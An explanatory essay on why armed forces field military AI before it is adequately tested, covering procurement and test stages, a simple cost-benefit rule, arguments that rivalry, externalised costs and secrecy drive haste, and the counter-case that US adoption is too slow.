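# Why armed forces field AI before it is ready: research funding, cost, war and the conduct of rivals

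## What it means to field military AI too early

Military AI is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise take human perception or judgement. Developers now make most of it by machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from many examples instead of following rules written by hand. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) divides military AI by task. Decision-support systems sort information or recommend actions, such as targets, to a human who decides. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Other software plans supply runs or handles office work. Wood and colleagues complain that people argue about "AI" as though it were one thing, when a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another. The complaint is fair, and it matters for deciding when to field a system, because a badly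 tested targeting tool can kill people, while a badly tested translation tool will mostly waste their time.

Azerbaijan, Israel, Ukraine and the United States have all used such software in war, but that does not mean it has changed their forces throughout. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, describes American military AI as growing but still mostly narrow, and finds wide barriers to its spread in peacetime and even in a limited war. Fielding means issuing a system to units for real use rather than trials. Diffusion is the slower process that follows, as units train, reorganise and become willing to use the system. A force can field a system too early and still be slow to diffuse it, so complaints of haste and delay are sometimes both right about the same army.

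Armed forces field an AI system too early when the expected harm that further testing would prevent outweighs the disadvantages of waiting for it. Harm to anyone counts, including civilians and allied troops as well as the force's own soldiers. Expected harm is judged by what people could have known at the time, so a system may have been fielded too early even if it does no damage, and a careful decision may still end in an accident.

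Waiting also has disadvantages, so fast adoption is not the same as premature adoption. In *AI on the Frontline*, a memo for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Kreps (2025) recalls that early laser-guided bombs in Vietnam were technically viable well before US forces used them widely. Long testing cycles, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine kept them in limited trials or niche roles for years, a delay that few would now call prudent.

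### From requirement to fielding

Goussac and Boulanin (2026) describe six phases of an ordinary military purchase in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Officials assess the operational need, turn it into technical requirements, look for suppliers, evaluate bids and choose one, manage the contract and delivery, and review the result. Governments designed this sequence for hardware, and it is slow. The US Air Force conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received the first aircraft in 2011. An AI system goes through seven steps on its way from idea to military unit, though in practice they overlap.

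The process starts with a requirement, which states what the force needs to do but currently cannot. Goussac and Boulanin want officials to also ask at this stage whether something without AI would work as well. The product is then developed, usually by a company, before it goes through test and evaluation. Developmental tests establish whether it meets its specification. Operational tests are much harder, because ordinary users try it under realistic conditions. The US Department of Defense (2024) has a manual devoted to operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

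Legal review is the fourth step. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. This wording is hard to apply to AI. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the protocol doesn't define "new", so it is unclear whether a model needs another review each time its developers retrain it. Software that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon, means or method.

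The next step is security approval, which requires someone to establish that an enemy cannot easily break into the system, corrupt its data or use it to reach the rest of the network. The US Department of Defense (2023) wants this tested with representative users in a realistic operating environment, which can include maintainers, network administrators and the help desk as well as the code. The department, also called the Department of War since 2025, later added a manual on cyber testing during development (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*).

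The last two steps are training and the decision to field. Training is easy to cut because no one notices it is missing until something goes wrong. Kreps observes that when deployment cycles shorten, operators rehearse fewer scenarios, and the ones dropped tend to be the difficult ones, with jamming, false signals or half the sensors gone. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons requires senior officials to approve the systems it covers before formal development and again before fielding.

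### Why AI is hard to test

Test and evaluation is the most important step in this sequence, and AI makes it harder. Goussac and Boulanin explain that a missile or an aircraft gives much the same output for the same input, so testers can measure its behaviour and repeat the measurement. With machine learning, engineers struggle to apply formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. They rely instead on simulations and trials, which give a partial picture. When a trial exposes a failure, they often cannot trace its cause, because nobody can follow how the model got from input to output.

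AI falls furthest short of expectations outside the conditions it was trained in. Verbruggen (2020), in *AI & Military Procurement*, warned that AI performs worse when real data differ from its training data. Much of what she wrote about the technology's limits is now out of date, but this point still holds, and in war an opponent works to make the two differ. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) argues that technology readiness levels, the scale on which defence ministries rate new equipment from basic idea to proven product, are too coarse for systems whose performance varies outside a controlled setting. The Center for a New American Security (2025), another US think tank, cautions that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate with how it performs in operations.

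General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, bring a further difficulty because their makers change them often. Some suppliers sell AI as a service and update it continuously over a network. A test report may then describe a version that users no longer have.

Users may also trust a system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and assume that its information is correct. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) describe both this and the opposite fault, in which operators trust a system too little and ignore or override it. Psychologists call a related tendency algorithm aversion. Language models encourage automation bias in particular, since they write fluent, confident prose whether or not the content is true. Testing the software alone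 will miss both faults, because they arise from how people use it.

Such errors can be hard to classify. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes, using the Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. Kreps, citing the investigators, treats this as a failure of preparation, because the system performed as designed and the operators misread ambiguous signals under stress. Boulanin and colleagues list it as a case of too little trust in automation. Both readings can be true, but they call for different remedies. Behavioural research on automation bias in military settings is also limited, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public.

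### Four shorter routes

Kreps identifies four ways AI now reaches units faster than the full sequence would allow, each of which leaves out something different.

Officially approved programmes can also field AI quickly, because they have senior sponsors and their own funding. Project Maven, a US effort that began by training software to detect objects in video, went from training to live use in under a year. It is still in service, and *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US commanders used the Maven Smart System in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a US defence information centre, list separate test guidance for major, middle-tier, urgent and software purchases, so even a fast US purchase has a testing stage on paper, though the testing may be less thorough in practice. In 2023 the US Department of Defense launched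 Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. The department said that its rules on responsible AI still applied, but Goussac and Boulanin could not establish from public documents how officials were to carry out thorough legal, safety and ethical review in that time.

Exercises offer a second route. During Talisman Sabre 2025, allied forces tried ConductorOS, a decision-support tool from the company BigBear.ai that combines data from many sensors. Exercises give developers quick feedback from real operators, but Kreps warns that without a determined enemy, they make a product look better than it is. Still, a force that keeps testing a tool after an exercise has gained evidence without skipping any of the usual testing.

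When a unit starts using a commercial or open-source tool without going through acquisition channels, it skips nearly all the steps that normally come before fielding. Kreps compares this with the 1990s, when soldiers took consumer GPS receivers into the field before anyone had arranged training or maintenance. One of her recent examples, a US soldier who paired two drones during an exercise, fits a little loosely because it mentions no AI product. Her stronger example is Ukraine, where soldiers coordinated over WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient, although they leaked data about who was talking to whom. In September 2024 the government banned Telegram on state-issued devices. Soldiers could start using public chatbots in the same way, and a commander may not know that anyone is using them.

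The last route to fielding AI too early is updating a system during a war. Ukraine's Delta, which combines drone, satellite and sensor data for commanders, began as an official programme. Developers then changed the live system while units were fighting, taking days rather than the months the old cycle took. The original may have passed every check, but each update is partly a new product that is tested in combat. This can work well if a fault shows quickly and does little harm, but it works badly for faults that nobody on the spot can see, such as a misidentified target that no one checks afterwards.

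Kreps calls speed "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for military advantage. Whether any of her four routes is premature depends on how much a force would have learned from the steps it skipped, and what it would have given up by taking them.

### A rule for deciding when to wait

Simple arithmetic makes that comparison easier to handle. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers, and no ministry should be expected to run on it. Suppose a force has a system at hand and must choose between fielding it now and testing it first. It should field now if

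B×T + C > (p0 − p1)×L

B is the monthly benefit of having the system, T is the number of months of testing that the force would skip, and C is the cost of the tests. The chance of serious failure is p0 before testing and p1 after it, and L is the loss from such a failure. The left side is what the force gives up by waiting, and the right side is the harm that waiting would avoid.

Suppose B = 2, T = 6, C = 0, p0 − p1 = 0.2 and L = 100. Waiting loses 12 and avoids an expected loss of 20, so the tests are worth the delay. Now suppose that the officials who decide would bear only 40 of the 100, while the rest would fall on foreign civilians, on allied troops or on whoever holds the post in five years. The officials compare 12 with 8 and field the system at once. Their arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out an externalised cost, the harm that falls on people other than those who made the decision,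 so the adoption is premature by the definition above.

If war raises B to 5, waiting six months means giving up 30, compared with the same 20. Fielding at once is then better than testing for six months, even when the officials count the whole loss.

A force at war should still test when the reduction in risk outweighs the harm from delay. With these numbers, a test that removes the full 0.2 is worth doing if it takes less than ten months in peace, or less than four in war. Testing can also be done in stages. If a single month of trials would remove half of the avoidable risk, it loses 5 in wartime through delay and saves 10, so it is worth doing. The other five months would lose 25 to save the remaining 10, so they are not. A wartime force that skips the first month has therefore fielded too early.

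The rule's weak point is that B and p0 are guesses until the system has been tested, and a system that does not work has no monthly benefit to lose. If a force has so few competent testers that six months of trials would find almost nothing, p0 − p1 shrinks towards zero and the rule favours fielding at once, even though the system is as dangerous as ever. The rule also only compares fielding now with fielding later. Somebody still has to judge whether the benefits over the system's life justify the remaining risk, and for some systems they will not.

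### What moves the terms

The causes of early fielding are either internal or external to the adopting state. Each affects the decision through one or more terms of the rule.

| Factor | Kind | Term it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Research led by industry | Internal | Buyers who depend on the supplier's evidence may overrate B and underrate p0 |
| Pressure to save money | Internal | C weighs more heavily; promised savings on staff add to B |
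| Procurement rules | Internal | They largely fix T |
| Testing staff and facilities | Internal | More capacity shortens T and widens the gap between p0 and p1 |
| Military culture | Internal | It affects how much of L officers count, and whether bad news about p0 reaches them |
| War | External | B rises; L can move either way |
| What rivals field or announce | External | B rises, because each month without the system seems more costly |
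| What rivals conceal | External | B becomes a guess, and may come out too high or too low |

Some factors change the actual value or danger of fielding a system early, while others change only someone's estimate of it. When a state is losing a war, a drone that works next month is worth more to it, and Ukraine's short approval times for new weapons make sense for that reason. A sales pitch raises only the buyer's estimate of a system's value. Verbruggen listed hype, talk of an arms race and Silicon Valley's habit of overpromising among the reasons why armed forces might field AI too soon, and added that military bureaucracies had too few experts to see through the hype. She worried most about systems that give a false impression of competence, since buyers rarely accept one that obviously fails. A government that cuts its testing staff, as the United States did in 2025, leaves the danger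 unchanged but becomes less able to detect it.

Rivalry is the hardest reason for early fielding to judge. Waiting puts a state at a real disadvantage if its opponent has a working system, but if the opponent has only announced one, both states can end up rushing to match a capability that neither has.

### SIPRI's warning in 2020

Rivalry of this kind was central to an early and detailed statement of the concern, the study of AI and nuclear weapons that Boulanin and colleagues published for SIPRI in June 2020. The study followed two years of research and workshops in Europe, Asia and the United States. They feared that a race for AI capabilities could lead states to adopt the technology "prematurely or irresponsibly". A state afraid of being left behind, particularly a technologically weaker one, might lower its standards of safety and reliability to field AI sooner. Under the rule, fear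 inflates B while L is as large as a loss can be. In SIPRI's announcement of the study, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, they called it imprudent for nuclear-armed states to rush AI into military use in general and nuclear use in particular.

The workshops worked through a scenario based on the night in 1983 when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. In the modern version, a machine-learning system raises the alarm and commanders have minutes to decide. Some participants expected automation bias to cause the harm, because the new system would detect more than the old one and operators would see less need to check it. A Russian expert disagreed, saying that false alarms happen all the time and that states with weapons on alert would not launch because of a warning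 from a single system. Others replied that an insecure state might lack the money or the will for such safeguards, and participants repeatedly mentioned North Korea.

Boulanin and colleagues acknowledged that this was informed speculation. They had little official information on how nuclear-armed states meant to use AI in their nuclear forces, and they expected adoption there to be slow and steady. They also thought AI was unlikely to set off a nuclear war without a political crisis. Their firmest finding was that no reliable method yet existed to verify that machine-learning systems were safe. Six years on, Goussac and Boulanin still describe the available methods as far from comprehensive.

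Critics had earlier warned that militaries might field AI too early in nuclear forces, and by then they were also accusing militaries of doing so in ordinary targeting. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) alleges a trend of fielding "undertested" AI to recommend targets, with Israel's use of it in Gaza as the leading example.

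## The case that armed forces are pushed to field AI before it is ready

Accusations of this kind concern particular systems, and a defence ministry can always answer that one system was a mistake. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues more broadly in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026) that the incentives inside armed forces will keep producing the same mistake. He writes that AI on the battlefield is "in a full sprint", and argues that the pressures that slow the adoption of new technology in civilian life are weak in armed forces and sometimes speed it up instead.

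### A normal technology, with one exception

The word "abnormal" is a reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. It expects AI's effects to take decades because people and organisations adapt slowly, and expects particular caution where errors have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A tool from the company Epic that hospitals used to predict sepsis shows why caution is needed. It seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases on the wards. One of its inputs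 was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test data contained part of the answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves "classified capabilities and unique dynamics", and they don't claim, as Sullivan does, that armed forces adopt it quickly. But their explanation of races supports his argument. They argue that companies neglect safety when other people bear the consequences of accidents, and that the race stops once regulation makes the companies bear them. They contrast nuclear weapons, which set off an arms race, with nuclear power, which did not, because a country that builds an unsafe reactor suffers most of the damage itself. Rival states have no regulator above them to make them bear the consequences of their accidents.

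### Three mechanisms

Sullivan starts with competition. A hospital loses little by waiting for a better tool, and patients may sue a doctor who relies on an unproven one, but a commander who waits may face an enemy that already uses AI. Since nobody knows how much AI will help that enemy, planners prepare for the worst case and favour early integration. Urgent-need authorisations and classified purchasing let them act on that preference, and under the US Department of Defense's AI strategy, exercises that make too little use of AI may lose funding. In the rule set out earlier, these pressures raise B, the monthly benefit that officials expect from having the system.

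The second mechanism is that taxpayers pay when a weapons project fails, whereas companies that rushed AI into hiring or customer service paid the legal costs themselves and damaged their reputations. In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic for competing products, which Sullivan takes as a sign that the department will accept losses no business would. Failures also kill people, and he points to Ukraine, which invites foreign firms to test weapons at the front, and to Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza.

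His argument about Gaza is partly legal. International humanitarian law requires an attacker to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike against its military advantage. Software that finds many more lawful targets allows many more strikes in which some civilian deaths are permissible, so total civilian deaths can rise steeply even if every strike complies with this rule.

Secrecy is the third mechanism. A judge can spot a legal citation that a chatbot invented, and job applicants can sue over a hiring tool that discriminates, but few outsiders can check a military system in this way. Insiders often cannot establish what happened either, and admitting a mistake does not help their careers. Classification keeps the data from independent researchers, and the state secrets privilege, which lets the US government withhold evidence from a court, can keep it from litigants. Officials may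 therefore continue to underestimate p0, the chance of serious failure.

The mechanisms do the most damage together, because an army that fields a bad tool in haste would normally learn from the harm, but it learns much less when the people harmed are foreigners and the records are secret. Sullivan wants the law of armed conflict to govern how developers design high-stakes systems, and wants bodies that can work with classified material to conduct stronger reviews before the systems are used.

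### Haste without an arms race

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, has a similar worry, though he starts from a more sceptical position. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses a definition under which military spending must grow abnormally fast to count as an arms race, by more than 10 per cent a year compared with a historical average of 4 or 5. One estimate put US military research and development on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. That figure is too old to settle whether there is an arms race today, but his warning doesn't depend on it.

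The belief that they are in a race can be enough to push states to field AI before it is ready. If officials expect a rival to field a system soon, they may cut testing to field theirs first, and the rival may do the same. Both then have accident-prone weapons and no advantage over each other. Scharre therefore advises governments to stop talking about an AI arms race. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, criticized the arms-race narrative more sharply in 2025, calling it "unsubstantiated" and saying it serves to justify the accelerated rollout of military AI.

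Armed forces may field AI too early even though they are conservative organisations. Scharre makes the good point that a force can be slow overall and still skip the tests that matter. The F-35 programme, for example, was slow but began production before the first test flight. Armed forces also tolerate accidents that few civilian employers would accept. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents killed more than 5,000 US service members, nearly 32 per cent of all deaths in the forces.

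His strongest example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off vertically. Four crashes during its development killed 30 people. Schedule pressure led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, in which a descending rotor loses lift in its own downwash. Vortex ring state caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

The V-22 shows that armed forces skip tests and that people die as a result, but the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case isn't evidence that fear of a rival was the cause. Scharre's examples of accidents linked to competition come from self-driving cars and airline autopilots, and he says only that competition may have played a role. A perceived race could plausibly lead armed forces to skip tests, but these cases don't establish that it has.

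### How much of this is about AI

The V-22's problems did not come from machine learning, which points to a weakness in Sullivan's case. He compares military AI with civilian AI, so he cannot tell whether the trouble comes from the AI or from the military. A comparison with other weapons would help, and it suggests that rivalry, externalised costs and secrecy are much older than AI. These conditions do not always produce haste, as Scharre notes that armed forces lag behind private firms in adopting information technology. Sullivan partly concedes that AI is not the whole cause when he calls the abnormality "institutional as much as technical". He also reports that misidentification caused about half of the civilian harm incidents that military researchers studied between 2007 and 2012. Those incidents predate the tools he criticises, and someone selling targeting software could cite the same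 figure to support it.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that testing can itself worsen AI's weakness in unfamiliar conditions. If engineers keep adjusting a weapon until it passes trials in Europe, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training data covered both. After fielding, its performance may also drift without the operators noticing. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for an AI weapon than for a conventional missile, so rushing an AI weapon into service is more dangerous.

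Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that policymakers who cannot tell how much AI weapons matter may overestimate them for fear of investing too little, and so rush to field them. They suggest that governments might seek out a conflict to test the weapons in, though they give no example of this. They also expect the rapid militarisation of general-purpose models to encourage premature deployment, especially in classified settings.

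Their remedy is regulation that AI researchers help to write. It would cover any system that cannot work without this risky kind of machine learning and uses it to decide or advise on lethal force, whether or not a human supervises. This includes software that recommends targets but excludes older automatic weapons with simple, predictable tracking. An international forum would set the standards for validating these systems and keep revising those standards. They would also ban AI from nuclear launch decisions and from commanding human soldiers. They point out that the US directive on autonomous weapons calls for review after model updates but does not specify how large an update must be.

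Simmons-Edler and colleagues support their claims about the technology better than their claims about its record in war. They list 26 military systems and class 14 of them as deployed, but the list doesn't show how well anyone tested them. In one of their example scenarios, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They cite two works for this scenario, a study of drivers' understanding of automated cars and a general essay on AI errors.

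### Costs and secrets that stay at home

Some of the costs that Sullivan calls external fall on the force that adopts the system. A foreign company testing a drone in Ukraine shifts the risk onto Ukrainians, but Ukraine bears the risk of the drones it adopts, because its own people die if a drone fails and may also die if it arrives late. Buying from four AI companies may waste money, but it also protects the buyer if one product turns out badly. The legal argument about Gaza would apply even to targeting software that never made a mistake. Further testing could not prevent that harm, so the argument is a reason to limit how armies use such software rather than evidence that they adopted it too early.

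Secrecy hides successes as well as failures. If a tool stopped a strike on the wrong house, the public would probably never hear of it. Officials can choose to release good news, so the public record may be too flattering, but outsiders can't tell by how much. Sullivan accepts that the real performance of Israel's systems is unknown. Secrecy is a reason to think errors will last longer, but it doesn't show that they are common.

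A force's own inspectors, if it has any, can still know about a fault that is kept from the public. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the US military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, which supports Sullivan's point that oversight is weak. But secrecy is far from complete, because the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, uncovered both this staff shortage and the missing V-22 tests.

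Sullivan's third mechanism should be strongest for decision-support systems used in targeting, whose errors can be hard to detect, and weak for cheap drones. An operator sees a drone fly into a tree, but a wrong name on a list of targets may never be discovered. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that carmakers suffer quickly for unsafe products because people can trace a crash to its cause, whereas the harms of social media are hard to attribute.

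### Whether commanders would refuse

Commanders have good reasons to reject unreliable tools. In AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, says people must be confident that AI will deliver violence only where they intend it. In the same article, Helen Toner of Georgetown University argues that the public underestimates military caution. She says commanders want to avoid friendly fire, civilian casualties and misidentified targets, which would make their missions fail.

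Survey evidence gives her some support. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) gave officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges descriptions of AI systems with randomly varied features. They trusted a system more if it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, and operated under human control and international oversight. He concludes that officers do not simply defer to machines. But the sample was small. *Trust but Verify*, his account for the Modern War Institute of surveying such officers, describes a convenience sample of nearly 100 that does not represent the US military.

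Cadets also did fairly well in *What is Human in Judgment?*. The researchers asked 236 of them to identify a target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public from nine countries. But they were answering a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, not making decisions under fire. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied, so a reliable system may get less scrutiny when it does fail.

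Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve systems they do not trust. Officers also work for superiors who want faster adoption. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pushing for it while Bradley urged care.

A commander's reluctance probably has more effect on how widely forces use AI than on the decision to field it. The Carnegie Endowment expects trust to determine the extent of use, and warns that gutting the US military's testing capacity could discourage adoption. Sullivan's "full sprint" does not distinguish fielding from widespread use. He notes that the US Department of Defense has deployed frontier models to millions of personnel, but that figure measures who has access to the models, not how much they use them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative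 AI in August 2024, but for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

### What the view predicts

None of these writers sets out a list of predictions, but their arguments imply the following.

| Factor | What the view predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Research led by industry | Forces that buy commercial AI field it on thinner evidence, especially in classified programmes | State-led programmes skip tests just as often |
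| Pressure to save money | Haste persists in rich forces that can afford to test | Skipped tests follow tight budgets and mostly disappear when money is available |
| Testing capacity | Extra testers change little while leaders reward speed | Well-staffed testers stop bad systems despite the same rivalry |
| Military culture | Officers who doubt a system approve it under pressure from above | Commanders regularly send unreliable tools back |
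| War | Forces skip even short tests that are worth the delay | Forces shorten testing but keep its most useful parts |
| What rivals field or announce | Testing shrinks after a rival's announcement, even a false one | Test schedules do not respond to rivals |
| What rivals conceal | Uncertainty leads planners to assume the worst and hurry | States that know less about a rival wait to learn more |

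Evidence on whether armed forces are pushed to field AI before it is ready has to come from programmes whose records are now public. If a lack of known failures is treated as proof of secrecy, no evidence could count against the view that they are.

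## The case that adopting AI too late is the greater danger

The officials who run AI policy at the US Department of Defense think the department has moved too slowly. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, holds that it has historically used too little AI and must now spread it through the whole workforce, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026). In the Carnegie Endowment study *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, also worries about delay, but he finds that much of it comes after fielding, in the years when units should be learning to use what they have received.

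### Orders to move faster

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the official case in an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) sent to its senior leaders on 9 January 2026. He calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and wants them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what its makers and users intend. Hegseth does not define the term or estimate either risk.

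He ordered the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers to get the latest frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to users within 30 days of public release. Officials must make this a primary criterion when they buy models. The strategy sets the 30 days as a delivery target and doesn't forbid tests that fit within them. But unless a company gives the department early access, a trial lasting several months would miss the target, and a newer model might be out by the time the trial ended.

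Hegseth also told Michael to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements not set by statute. US law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions, as Steckler points out, so the board cannot waive those. Directive 3000.09 and the department's guidance on responsible AI are policy rather than law, so in principle the board could waive parts of both. The strategy also lists test and evaluation among the areas where "blockers" must be removed, which could mean either that officials should remove whatever delays testing or that testing is itself a blocker.

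Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war". Delay does more harm in war than in peace, so an official who uses wartime estimates of that harm in peacetime will skip tests that are worth running.

Hegseth's claim about risk is easy to accept for a chatbot that drafts memos, since a mistake usually does little harm and the writer has a good chance of spotting it, but much harder to accept for a model inside a targeting tool. The 30-day rule applies equally to both.

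President Trump extended the push to the intelligence agencies on 5 June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he tells them and the armed forces to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". They have 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that their staff no longer have to use worse models than the public. He also orders an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, standard test methods within 120 days, and plans for an AI test range if the money is available.

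Commentators disagree about which of these orders matter more. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more careful administration than the one that took office in 2025. The privacy group EPIC takes the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The text supports either reading, because an order to write test methods does not determine how much testing anyone will do.

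NATO's members had already agreed on a less hurried timetable in the *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), which their leaders endorsed in June 2025. They aim to bring new technology of all kinds into their forces, generally within 24 months of identifying a need for it. They allow about 12 months for testing and integration once they have found a possible product. They also promise to accept more "acquisition and procedural risks", which seems to mean that they will tolerate some failed purchases, not more dangerous equipment for soldiers. NATO (2026) restated the 24-month commitment in July 2026. The American target covers only the delivery of a finished model, so the two periods are not directly comparable, but NATO's plan leaves far more time to find faults.

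US officials are still impatient to field AI. In September 2026 the department's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

### Why buying a system is not enough

Adoption-capacity theory, developed by the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, tries to explain why some forces adopt new technology faster than others. As Steckler summarises it, speed depends on money and on the internal changes needed to use the technology at scale. A better version of a familiar weapon mostly takes money, but a technology that needs new units, new training and different career paths also takes reorganisation. A rich force may therefore adopt such a technology slowly, and a poorer one that reorganises more easily may overtake it.

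The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a state's capacity to diffuse a technology, and not merely to invent it, determines whether it gains a transformative military advantage. He calls the mistake of looking only at invention the "innovation fallacy". If he is right, a country with weaker models but better-prepared units could gain more from AI than a rival with the best AI companies. Coming second in building models would then matter less than Michael suggested when he declared, at the launch of the Department of War's chatbot platform, that there was "no prize for second place" in the race for AI dominance.

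### Eight barriers

Steckler builds on both writers. He sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds, using autonomous drones as his case study. He draws on his own service and on interviews with defence officials, academics, people in industry and people with experience of the war in Ukraine. The right-hand column of the table shows what he expects in a total war with an equal opponent.

| Barrier | An example of how it slows adoption | Expected effect of a total war |
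|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry the sensors and computers that good autonomy needs | More money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Officers fit new systems around the ones they know | Officers resist at first, then give way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Several offices share responsibility for one purchase | Decisions speed up quickly |
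| Political obstacles | Members of Congress protect old programmes and the jobs that go with them | Most resistance collapses early |
| Industrial challenges | US drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but these shortages last |
| Testing and evaluation | Trials cost time and money | Trials get shorter, though commanders still insist on some minimum of safety |
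| Integration | Units lack doctrine, training and spare parts for the system | The work stays complex however urgent it is |
| Oversight | People must approve missions and the use of force | Some approvals speed up, but commanders keep their authority |

His most detailed example is the US Army's attempt to team Apache attack helicopters with the RQ-7 Shadow, a surveillance drone. In Iraq in 2006, the Army had flown drones alongside Apaches in a task force that kept changing its methods and equipment as it learned. A commander there said that teaming raised mission success rates from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent.

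From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow drone, partly to replace a retiring scout helicopter. The Shadow took a long time to launch, could not fly in some weather that Apaches handled easily, and gave busy pilots more to do. Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, recalls that infantry units had considered it a "valued asset", but aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army still kept the pairing until 2025 and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the idea.

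Steckler blames a culture that treated drones as accessories to helicopters and gave junior officers no good way to report that the combination did not work. That is a fair account of inertia, since an organisation that ignores its own pilots will be slow to adopt good ideas and to drop bad ones. But the case also supports those who complain of haste, because the Army committed to an unsuitable drone when a frank trial in 2014 might have exposed the problem within months.

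Replicator fell far short for more ordinary reasons. By its August 2025 deadline, it had delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands. Most were Switchblades, small munitions that can circle before they strike. They cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was largely to blame. The initiative had no budget line of its own, so the money came from the services, which required it to use their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and two offices then managed the Switchblade, one for the airframe and one for the munition. Steckler adds that American industry could not have built cheap drones in large numbers anyway.

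A defence official told Steckler that in 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis of Yemen, the captain of a warship put off installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using the system in combat. Steckler takes this as an example of how trust suffers when a crew has neither doctrine nor training for a new tool. But the captain may have been right, because a crew in the middle of a fight is badly placed to discover a system's faults. Without knowing what the update did, nobody can tell whether the delay did any harm.

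The cases show that the US military can be very slow to absorb a system, but not how often this happens. Steckler chose them to illustrate barriers, though he includes one case of fast adoption. LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that its maker reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed, flew in combat less than a year after a company with perhaps 15 employees won a $30 million contract for it. Steckler also says that autonomous drones are among the hardest military uses of AI, so his cases probably overstate the delay for software.

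### Counting users

Software has spread much faster than drones. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense launched GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini. The following May, Michael said that the department's AI users had increased from roughly 80,000 to about 1.5 million within a year (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). If the figures are accurate, they are strong evidence against the view that the department cannot change quickly.

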